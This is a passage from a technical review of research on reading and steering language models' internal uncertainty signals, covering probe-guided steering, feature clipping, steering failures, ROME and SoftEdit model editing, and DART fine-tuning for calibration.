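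Steering every question more gently also reduces the damage to right answers, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the two approaches at equal levels of that damage. This comparison was more favorable to the probe. Steering only the flagged questions produced more abstentions on uncertain errors in all three models, though the size of the benefit varied a lot: 29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

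Selective steering can also fail when the cases worth protecting are rare. *VERS* (2026) describes attempts to shorten a small reasoning model's work by steering it away from doubt, except when the doubt would lead it to fix a mistake. Only 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt led to a fix. A probe could predict when one of these useful episodes was about to start with an AUROC of 0.84, but switching off the steering at those points did not improve the trade-off between accuracy and length. Building the steering direction only from unnecessary doubts did not improve it either. Because useful episodes are so rare, even a fairly good probe probably raises many false alarms for each one it finds.

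### Clipping features in image classifiers

Some networks allow a selective change in confidence without a probe. In *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration*, Tao, Dong and Xu (2025) studied image classifiers, which turn a picture into a vector of features and compute class probabilities from it. They found that, among predictions made with more than 95% confidence, about 30% of the features had clearly higher values when the prediction was wrong.

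Their method caps every feature x at a threshold c:

x' = max(min(x, c), −c)

Clipping at c = 0.6 changes the features (0.2, 0.5, 1.8) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) and leaves (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) unchanged. The cap therefore has the largest effect on images with unusually large features, which include many of the confident mistakes. In a ResNet-50 classifier, clipping raised the average entropy of the output from 0.08 to 0.57 for confident wrong predictions, and from 0.003 to 0.15 for confident right ones. Tao and colleagues also prove that, if the features follow a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, clipping changes their entropy more when their variance is larger.

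Like temperature scaling, the method has one adjustable number, which the researchers fitted on held-out images. The table shows ECE in percent. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are standard image collections with 100 and 1,000 classes.

| Classifier and dataset | Original | Temperature scaling | Feature clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 17.52 | 5.72 | 3.98 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.69 | 2.08 | 1.74 |
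| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 6.66 | 1.65 | 3.08 |
| ViT-L-16, ImageNet | 5.24 | 5.73 | 5.04 |

With the same amount of tuning, clipping values inside the network beat temperature scaling, the standard correction to its output, in most tests, though not for DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. Clipping had almost no effect on accuracy, which went from 76.70% to 76.74% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. However, calibration can be sensitive to the clipping threshold. For ResNet-50 on the simpler CIFAR-10 dataset, the best threshold was 0.23, which gave an ECE of 1.10%. A threshold of 0.15 made the classifier so underconfident that its ECE exceeded 25%, although accuracy stayed close to the original.

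ViT-L-16, the only transformer in the table, gained little. It had few extreme cases to correct. None of its wrong predictions on ImageNet had a confidence above 95%, while ResNet-50 had 161 such predictions.

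## Why a signal that can be read often cannot be steered

Most of the steering experiments so far tried to change how confident a model was, or how confident it sounded. A more ambitious aim is making a model that is about to go wrong give the right answer instead. A probe can often predict the mistake, so some experiments have pushed the hidden state toward the side where right answers lie. This has hardly helped in most tests, and in some it has made the model worse.

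### A null result on medical questions

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B reason through 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. Liu mainly targeted mistakes on questions the model got right in at least six of its ten attempts, and calls these mistakes overthinking. They made up 31% of all wrong attempts. A probe at its best layer distinguished them from correct attempts with 81.5% accuracy.

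Liu then tried to correct mistakes on new questions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Questions | Change in accuracy | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector chosen for the type of error | 1,273 | −0.2 | −2.8 to +2.4 |
| Vectors built from one or three directions, by type of error | 1,273 | −0.8 to +1.8 | all intervals include zero |
| Steering only when a probe gives low confidence | 300 | −3.0 to +2.7 | all p > 0.3 |
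| One direction shared by all types of error | 1,273 | −12.1 | p < 0.001 |

The vector in the first row corrected 32.0% of the model's wrong answers and made 17.4% of its right answers wrong. Since the model was right about 65% of the time, each change affected about 11% of all questions, so the gains and losses canceled out. When Liu used the same code to steer the model toward refusal, it refused more borderline requests, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

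The shared direction pointed from wrong attempts toward right ones, yet adding it lowered accuracy the most. Several other settings also lowered accuracy, by about 3 to 6 points. The size of the largest drop is odd because the error-specific vectors point almost the same way as the shared one and did not lower accuracy at the same strength. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along a shared direction raised accuracy by only 0.5 points.

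The null result has limits too. The first interval still allows a gain of 2.4 points. Liu also built the vectors from attempts sampled at a temperature of 0.8 but tested them at 0.1, where the model makes far fewer overthinking mistakes. This mismatch probably doesn't explain the failure, since steering at the matching temperature lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on 300 questions.

### Correcting the answer or correcting the confidence

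The medical questions had up to five options. A probe can show that the chosen option is probably wrong, but its single number doesn't identify which of the others is right. A fixed steering vector pushes every hidden state the same way, whichever option is correct. Confidence is an easier target because it is a single number. Steering might therefore correct confidence even if it fails to correct answers, but Liu measured only accuracy in the steering tests.

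The same hidden states were useful for deciding when to trust the model. Declining to answer the 40% of test questions on which a correctness probe's confidence was lowest raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. The probe's AUROC was only 0.610, but this was higher than the 0.569 reached by the best of five simple measures, such as output entropy.

Sadeghi and Becker also found this difference when they steered models toward "unknown", which turned many uncertain errors into abstentions. They looked separately at questions that a model got wrong but answered correctly in at least one of five further samples, so it could produce the correct answer. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors in the three models, while a random vector corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions, and the vector was meant to produce abstentions, but the results don't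 suggest that it helped the models recall facts.

### The best probe is not the average difference

Geometry gives one reason why a good probe can make a poor steering vector. Let d be the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, such as right and wrong answers. Let S be the within-class covariance, a table of how widely the hidden states of each class spread in every direction. If both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the best linear probe is

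w = S⁻¹ d

The classes differ along d. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives more weight to directions with little spread, even if the class averages hardly differ along them.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, d = (1, 0.2), and S = diag(1, 0.01). The averages differ by 1 in the first number, which has a standard deviation of 1. They differ by only 0.2 in the second, but its standard deviation is 0.1, so this gap is twice as wide relative to the spread. The probe divides each gap by the variance:

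w = (1 / 1, 0.2 / 0.01) = (1, 20)

cos(w, d) = (1 × 1 + 0.2 × 20) / (1.02 × 20.02) ≈ 0.24

The probe separates the classes much better than a classifier that uses d, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.77. However, adding d moves the average wrong state exactly onto the average right state, while adding a vector of the same length along w changes the first number by only 0.05 and the second by 1.02, about five times the gap between the classes. This raises the probe's score four times as much as adding d does. Adding w will leave the model's behavior almost unchanged if later layers use the first number, but will steer it well if they use the second, so we can't tell from the geometry alone which vector is better.

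Sadeghi and Becker tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B with a series of directions running from the probe to the mean difference:

w(λ) = (S + λI)⁻¹ d

Here I is the identity matrix. The direction is close to the ideal probe when λ is small and close to d when λ is large. There are fewer examples than dimensions, so S has no inverse and λ must be greater than zero. As in their abstention experiment, they matched the directions by their effect on unrelated text.

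For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But steering worked best in a direction closer to the mean difference than to the probe in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. On truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference did.

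The size of this disadvantage is less consistent. On sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the mean difference. In Gemma, removing an instruction from the truthfulness prompts cut the mean difference's effect by two thirds, which is the main reason the direction near the best probe then steered 30% more strongly than the mean difference. Llama was the only model in which the mean difference produced clearly more abstentions than the probe, and abstention is the behavior closest to calibration.

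The researchers also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and the mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. Part of the larger loss in steering effect may come from the maps, which fit the test texts less well than neutral text.

Adding the mean difference can even have the opposite of the intended effect. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with questions about invented places such as "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the invented names from real ones perfectly, but adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A direction taken from the output layer's weights for words such as "cannot" had more effect. The angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one did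 not predict how steerable a behavior was, because it was close to a right angle for both steerable and unsteerable behaviors.

### Taking a truth direction apart

A direction can influence a model even if most of the signal a probe measures along it has no effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a direction in Gemma 2 9B that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They told the model to answer deceptively and counted how often an intervention switched its reply between "True" and "False".

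They used a sparse autoencoder to break the hidden states into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how much a small change in its activation would change the gap between the logits of "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

| What the researchers removed | Replies switched |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
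| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features that best match the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Sixteen features reproduced two thirds of the direction's effect. The features that best match the probe changed the probe's score about three times as much as those sixteen but switched about half as many replies. One reason is that a feature can match the probe's direction but rarely be active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by both match and activation, 16 features switched 17.6% of replies, nearly as many as the whole direction. The probe contained information about what to change, but its largest weights were a poor guide to it.

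In a test with 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 replies from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to control how readily the model answers "True" rather than whether it answers truthfully.

### Confidence and backtracking

Reasoning models provide a clearer example of a confidence direction that affects later behavior. These models often reach an answer, write something like "Wait", and check it again. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters. In about 87% of attempts, the models proposed only one distinct answer, but they typically proposed it five to nine times before stopping.

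The researchers built two difference-in-means directions. The confidence direction runs from proposed answers the model rated low to those it rated high, on a scale from 0 to 9. The commitment direction runs from earlier proposals to final ones. The table shows the difference between steering fully one way and fully the other.

| Model | Direction | Probability that the next word starts backtracking | Confidence rating (0–9) |
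|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | Confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | Commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changed both the ratings and the backtracking. The commitment direction changed backtracking about as much but had a far smaller effect on the ratings. Near the layers where steering worked best, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.028. Directions at nearly right angles can therefore have similar effects on a behavior, perhaps because later layers combine them. This also weakens any inference from the near-right angle that Miao and Ungar found between accuracy and stated confidence.

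Raising confidence after an early proposal shortened the rest of the reasoning by 1,323 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy. Steering gently from the first token shortened whole responses by 8% to 20%, but it also removed some useful checks, and Olmo's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Cheng and colleagues built the direction from the models' own confidence ratings and measured how far steering moved those ratings. This is evidence of control over confidence, but they did not measure whether the steered ratings matched accuracy any better.

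### A readout with no influence?

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the signal for reasoning errors is diagnostic but not causal, meaning that it can reveal an error but cannot be used to correct it. A probe predicted whether Qwen2.5-3B had solved a math problem with an AUROC of 0.95. The model's own ratings differed little between wrong and right solutions, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong ones and 4.87 for right ones.

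None of their attempts to use the signal worked well. Steering raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 53% to at most 56%, and lowered it to 47% at the highest strength. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60% to at most 64%. But they steered only along the probe's weight vector, which may be a poor direction for steering because of the geometry described above.

Another experiment copied hidden states from correct solutions into wrong ones for the same problem. Replacing the states entirely lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and blending the two sets equally lowered it to zero. The copied states came from a different text and did not fit the surrounding context, so the broken output is weak evidence about whether the model uses the error signal.

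Another of their tests left the model unchanged. They sampled 12 solutions to each problem and chose the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong. In the smaller model, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. In the larger model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice, 70% against 72%. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for about 90% of the problems, so better selection could have raised accuracy substantially.

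A signal can help choose among finished solutions without influencing the model, so this failure suggests that the probe mostly detected hard problems. Yuan and colleagues found that the smaller model's right and wrong solutions to the same problem differed in average score by 0.55 standard deviations. For bell-shaped scores, that corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65.

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in probes of Qwen3 models. By restarting solutions from many intermediate points, they identified the step after which the model almost never recovered. When the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong solutions had such a step partway through, a correctness probe still rated them more likely right than wrong 81% of the time. No single probe located the step better than a rule based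 only on the solution's length. A steering method that relied on these probes would often act at the wrong moment or not at all.

### Weighing the explanations

Using the wrong direction explains some failures, especially when researchers reuse a probe's weights, but not all of them, because Liu also steered along mean differences. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles, then tried steering it with probe weights, mean differences, and vectors optimized directly to make correct final answers more likely. Probes predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of a solution, but none of the vectors consistently improved the model's reasoning.

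Another possible reason is that the network does not use the information. This is plausible at some positions, such as those where Kumaran and colleagues could read Gemma's confidence but not change it. As a general explanation, it fits poorly with Tiwari and colleagues' results and with another of Liu's experiments, in which removing the overthinking direction lowered medical accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. The model seems to use something along that direction, though what it uses may be part of the medical reasoning rather than a signal of error.

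A third possibility is that the right change depends on the current hidden state, so no fixed vector would work. Liu trained a small neural network to choose a different change for each state. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. This is the best evidence that the model uses the signal nonlinearly, but it is a single modest gain, and the unsteered model's accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run.

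The same information may also travel by several routes, so changing one leaves the others intact. When Liu removed three directions that distinguish types of error, a classifier tested on separate data did almost as well as before. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction can't show whether a network needs the information, and recommends training a new probe after the removal. If the new probe still works, the information is still there.

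Finally, the probe may be too weak to steer the model, even with a high AUROC. This explanation has strong support for correcting answers, because Yuan and colleagues' probe was poor at choosing between solutions to the same problem. But a better probe might not be enough, because knowing that an answer is wrong is far more useful for lowering confidence in it than for replacing it. When Yuan and colleagues used the true labels to decide when the model should try again, its accuracy rose by only one point.

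These explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test on one model. The test would need questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting how hard a question is.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Compare the probe, the mean difference and an optimized vector, with equal effects on unrelated text | Only the optimized vector helps on new questions |
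| Unused information | Remove the signal until newly trained probes fail | Answers and confidence stay the same |
| Nonlinear use | Train an edit that depends on the hidden state | It works where every fixed vector fails |
| Redundant pathways | Edit one location, then all locations that carry the signal | Only the combined edit works |
| Too weak a probe | Use true labels to decide when and which way to steer | Steering begins to work |

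Each test should record accuracy and calibration separately, since an edit could improve one without the other. The questions must also leave room for change in both directions. In one steering test from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the model gave no truthful answers even before the intervention, so the test could have detected only an increase. Steering in the same direction on every question can also help on some and hurt on as many others, leaving the average unchanged. To check for this, the paper also tested a version that used the correct label to choose the direction for each question.

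## Building calibration changes into the weights

Unlike steering, a change to the weights stays in the model. Researchers make such changes mainly through model editing and fine-tuning. Model editing computes a small change to chosen weights, usually to replace a single fact. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples and adjusts many weights a little at a time. Both can bring a model's probabilities much closer to a target, but so far little of the improvement has come from locating an uncertainty signal first.

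### Rewriting a stored fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the vectors for the name, and restored one hidden state at a time to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the feed-forward layers contributed much more than attention.

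ROME treats a feed-forward layer as a memory. The first half of the layer turns the hidden state into a list of neuron activations, the key k. A matrix W then turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. If the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that leads the model to answer "Seattle", changing W so that the same key retrieves a different value should change the answer.

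To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key k\* and a new value v\*. It takes the key from the neuron activations at the end of the name, averaged over 50 random openings. It finds the value by gradient descent, searching for a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". It then changes the matrix in one step:

W' = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

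C describes how other keys are usually spread, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. In an invented example with two-number keys, let W be the identity matrix, so every key retrieves itself. The name's key k\* is (1, 1) and the new value is (3, 1), so the gap is (2, 0). Suppose other keys tend to have large first numbers and small second ones, with C = diag(4, 1). Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1), Λ = (1.6, 0), and the new matrix has rows (1.4, 1.6) and (0, 1).

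The key (1, 1) now retrieves exactly (3, 1). Another key, (2, 0), used to retrieve (2, 0) and now retrieves (2.8, 0). Without C, the same edit would have moved it to (4, 0), so C reduces the damage to other memories. (Null-space editing goes further and confines the change to directions that other keys hardly use.)

The method works well on its own terms. In a test with 10,000 facts, edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

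### Does the location matter?

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit from their causal tracing results, averaged over many facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best on the facts that tracing places in the edited layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already answered correctly. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

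The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible increase at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and all the others, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the result held up with other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. Hase and colleagues also tried four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, with several editing methods, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.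 They suggest that many layers can store a fact, even if only some do. Tracing did help by showing that the last token of the name is a good position to edit.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) trained a probe on each of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads and picked the 16 heads whose probes best separated truthful from untruthful answers to TruthfulQA questions. Adding difference-in-means vectors at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that truthfulness is located in the 16 heads.

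Wang and Veitch then replaced the difference-in-means vectors with edits trained to favor truthful answers. With these better edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the 16 chosen by probes, and about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five were each enough to get the full effect, and none of those five had a high probing accuracy. The original advantage of the probed heads came largely from how the researchers had built the vectors.

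Other results are less one-sided:

- Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in blanked-out tokens in any order. Tracing and editing both favored early-to-middle layers at the last token of the name, but the best layers did not match exactly, so they chose the layers by trying them.
- *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers in Gemma 3. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing, and 96.0% when a separate module chose the layers for each input.
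- *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the kind of localization matters. Edits were more robust when they targeted the components that look up a fact than when they targeted components that turn it into an output.

A successful edit at some location is therefore weak evidence that the model stores the information there. Researchers can't confirm that they have found a confidence signal just by changing the weights near it and seeing the model's confidence change.

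### What fact editing does to confidence

Editing a fact also changes how confident the model is in it. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) tests three editing methods on ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. ROME changes one layer's weights, MEND uses a small auxiliary network to compute the weight changes, and IKE puts the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights.

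They replaced true facts with false ones, such as making Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, so that the models could not already know the answers. Before editing, an answer counted as right if it matched the true fact, and afterward if it matched the new one. The researchers took the product of the answer's token probabilities as the model's confidence. The table shows some results for ROME when they asked about each fact in different words from those used for the edit. (The average confidence follows from their figures for accuracy and for the signed gap between the two.)

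| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 18.4% → 52.9% | 15.2% → 42.5% | 0.057 → 0.106 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat version | 21.6% → 40.3% | 32.0% → 43.3% | 0.107 → 0.066 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.0% → 69.0% | 12.7% → 54.7% | 0.127 → 0.143 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 20.5% → 64.2% | 24.3% → 55.6% | 0.051 → 0.089 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.5% → 67.3% | 9.4% → 51.6% | 0.038 → 0.157 |

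Accuracy rose more than confidence in all ten models, though only barely in one. ECE got worse in six. With the original wording, ROME often improved calibration, because the edited models were almost always right and their confidence was high.

Hasegawa and colleagues think this happens because an edit counts as successful once the new answer becomes the most likely one. The method does not push the probability any higher than that. If "Syria" has a probability of 0.55 on every such question, the model will always answer "Syria", with an accuracy of 100% and a confidence of 55%.

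Chat training tends to make models overconfident, which editing can partly offset. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, for example, editing reduced overconfidence from 10.4 points to 3.0. This is a side effect, since fact editing does not optimize for calibration. Another weakness of the comparison is that two of the models, both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, got none of the original facts right by this scoring, which suggests that they answered in a different format.

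### Editing in several answers at once

Ordinary editing assumes that each question has one right answer. SoftEdit, the method in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* by Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), instead takes a question and a set of answers with target probabilities, and changes the model so that it gives each answer with about its target probability.

Suppose 50% of people asked to name something to take to the beach said "towel", 30% said "sunscreen" and 20% said "umbrella". A model that says "towel" 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time would match this distribution poorly, even though its most common answer is the same.

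SoftEdit changes only the output layer, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row and the final hidden state, z = w·h. The method adds a learned change only to the rows for tokens that appear in the target answers and for the token that ends a reply. If the change to a row is δ, the token's logit changes by δ·h, so the same edit can have different effects on different questions.

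Training finds these changes by minimizing a loss with three terms:

L = L_align + λ_gen (L_gen + λ_loc L_loc)

The alignment term matches the target on the edited question:

L_align = Σ p(k) ln(p(k) / q(k)) + average loss on the rest of each answer

Here p(k) is the target probability of answer k, and q(k) is the probability the model gives to its first token. In the beach example, the sum starts at 0.52 and would be zero if the model matched the target. The second part trains the model to finish each answer once it has started. Without this part, the model often picked a suitable first token but failed to write the complete answer.

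The generalization term is meant to preserve the match when someone rephrases the question:

L_gen = Σ p(i) p(j) ‖J(i) − J(j)‖²

J(i) is the gradient of q(i) with respect to the hidden state, so it measures how the probability of answer i changes when the hidden state moves slightly. The term is small when the plausible answers change together, which helps keep their proportions stable. Pairs of likely answers get the most weight. For example, "towel" and "sunscreen" have a weight of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while "sunscreen" and "umbrella" have a weight of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

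The locality term keeps the edit from imposing the target distribution when the context calls for a different one. For each answer, SoftEdit creates a prompt that states the answer, such as "The answer to [question] is umbrella", followed by the question. It then trains the model to give that answer with a probability near 1. In tests with only the alignment term, the edit generalized poorly. Adding the generalization term fixed this but damaged locality, and using all three terms gave the best balance.

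SoftEdit applies these changes temporarily. It stores each one with a numerical summary of its question, made by a separate encoder. When a new question arrives, the system finds the closest stored question and checks whether it is close enough, and a small language model checks whether the two are paraphrases. If the new question passes both checks, the system adds the stored change to the output layer for that reply only.

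Qiu and colleagues tested SoftEdit on questions that each model had answered wrongly before editing. The questions came from VQAv2, where ten people answer each question about a picture, and ProtoQA, which has common-sense questions like the beach example. The first three columns below show how closely the model's distribution matched people's answers before and after editing, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column is the share of answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same.

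| Model | Edited question | Rephrased question | Similar question, different answers | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (pictures) | 0.08 → 0.97 | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 92% |
| InstructBLIP-7B (pictures) | 0.17 → 0.98 | 0.17 → 0.88 | 0.31 → 0.64 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (pictures) | 0.11 → 0.89 | 0.12 → 0.82 | 0.51 → 0.65 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 → 0.95 | 0.04 → 0.72 | 0.07 → 0.47 | 76% |
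| Mistral-7B | 0.03 → 0.93 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.11 → 0.52 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 → 0.93 | 0.06 → 0.73 | 0.17 → 0.52 | 77% |

SoftEdit generalized better than the other editors, even when they used the same target distributions. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on the targets scored 0.81 on the edited questions and 0.55 on rephrased ones. GRACE, an editor that stores replacement activations, matched SoftEdit's 0.95 on the edited questions but scored only 0.44 on rephrased ones. In Qwen3-VL-4B, GRACE scored 0.92 on the edited questions, slightly higher than SoftEdit. SoftEdit also works if people rank the answers instead of giving probabilities.

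Its main weakness, shown in the last column, is that the three text models changed their answers to between 23% and 31% of unrelated questions, so the retrieval step must often have applied an edit where it didn't belong. GRACE left at least 97% of answers to such questions unchanged.

Temperature scaling did not solve this problem because it can't reorder wrongly ranked answers. But SoftEdit also had the full distribution of people's answers to each question, which is far more information than temperature scaling uses.

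SoftEdit sets the probabilities of particular answers without locating or editing a representation of uncertainty. It changes only the output layer, so the hidden state at the end of the question is identical before and after the edit, and any probe there would give the same score. The target also differs from calibration in the usual sense, because a probability of 0.5 for "towel" means that half of the people asked would say it, not that it has a 50% chance of being correct.

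### Fine-tuning along ambiguity directions

Nikas and colleagues started from a representation inside the network. They took sentences with more than one meaning and paired each with a version that has only one. For example, they paired "John and Anna are married" with "John and Anna are married to each other". They had 907 such pairs for four types of ambiguity, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each type at every layer.

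To choose a layer, they asked the model whether each sentence was ambiguous and steered it in both directions. They measured how far this moved the log-odds of "Yes", and subtracted the average shift for clear sentences from the average shift for ambiguous ones:

selectivity = average shift on ambiguous sentences − average shift on clear sentences

A direction that only made the model say "Yes" more often would score near zero. The best layers were usually in the lower middle of the network, although the selective effect was weak.

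Steering also changed what the models wrote, sometimes for the worse. Without steering, one model answered a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born with a confidence of 5 out of 5. With the ambiguity direction added, it called the question slightly ambiguous and invented a fifteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1965, to explain why. It still chose the right answer, but its confidence fell to 4.

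Their fine-tuning method, DART (Direction-Aligned Regularization for Tuning), uses the four directions to restrict what training can change. It builds on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune cheaply, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank matrix to add to some of them. While LoRA runs, DART compares the hidden state h at the chosen layer with the hidden state h₀ of the original model on the same question. It penalizes any difference that lies outside the space spanned by the ambiguity directions:

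L = (1 − λ) × answer loss + λ ‖(I − P)(h − h₀)‖²

P projects a vector onto the ambiguity directions, so I − P keeps only the part outside them. The weight λ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Training mostly improves the answer when this probability is low, and mostly preserves the hidden state outside the ambiguity directions when it is high.

Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, the only ambiguity direction is (1, 0, 0), and training has changed the hidden state by (2, 1, 0). The penalty applies only to the 1, because the 2 lies along the ambiguity direction. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9, the answer loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and the total loss is 0.1 × 0.105 + 0.9 × 1 ≈ 0.91. With the same answer probability, a change of (2, 0, 0) would give a total loss of about 0.01.

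Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and the four directions leave at most four dimensions free. DART therefore penalizes nearly every change at that layer, and it also reduces the pressure to raise the probability of answers that are already likely. Either effect could improve calibration regardless of what the four directions represent. To test this, Nikas and colleagues repeated the training with random directions in place of the ambiguity directions.

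The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA, a set of open questions, many with several readings. Smooth calibration error is a version of ECE that does not depend on the choice of bins. The utility score reflects how useful the confidence would be for deciding when to accept an answer, and F1 measures word overlap with the reference answers.

| Method | Smooth calibration error | Utility score | F1 |
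|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering with an ambiguity direction | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| Plain LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Fine-tuning alone brings most of the gain. Plain LoRA reduced the error by 0.416, which is 92% of DART's total reduction of 0.453. The ambiguity directions seem to add something, since DART's error is a third lower than with random directions, and it is also lower on MMLU and TruthfulQA. But DART's utility score is almost the same as plain LoRA's, so their confidence scores would be about equally useful for deciding which answers to accept. DART's answers also overlap less with the reference answers.

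Part of the improvement from fine-tuning may also come from learning the format of the task. The original model matched a reference answer exactly only 42.6% of the time but was nearly always close to certain. Fine-tuning on 5,000 AmbigQA questions taught it the form of the reference answers and gave it a separate target answer for each reading of an ambiguous question. Both would bring confidence and measured accuracy closer together. Learning the format can't explain the whole improvement, because the versions trained on MMLU were also better calibrated on TruthfulQA without further training.

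Post-hoc calibration substantially reduced the original model's error too. Combining it with LoRA or DART often gave a further improvement, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than rescale the confidence. The evidence for steering was weaker, since its gain in utility remained after post-hoc calibration in only one of the seven models. The gains from every method were generally smaller with verbalized confidence.

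Nikas and colleagues caution that DART's success does not show that they found the model's representation of ambiguity. The directions might instead represent difficulty or a general tendency to hedge. AmbigQA records which questions have several readings, so a more direct test would be to check whether DART lowers confidence mainly on those questions.

### Training a model to report its uncertainty

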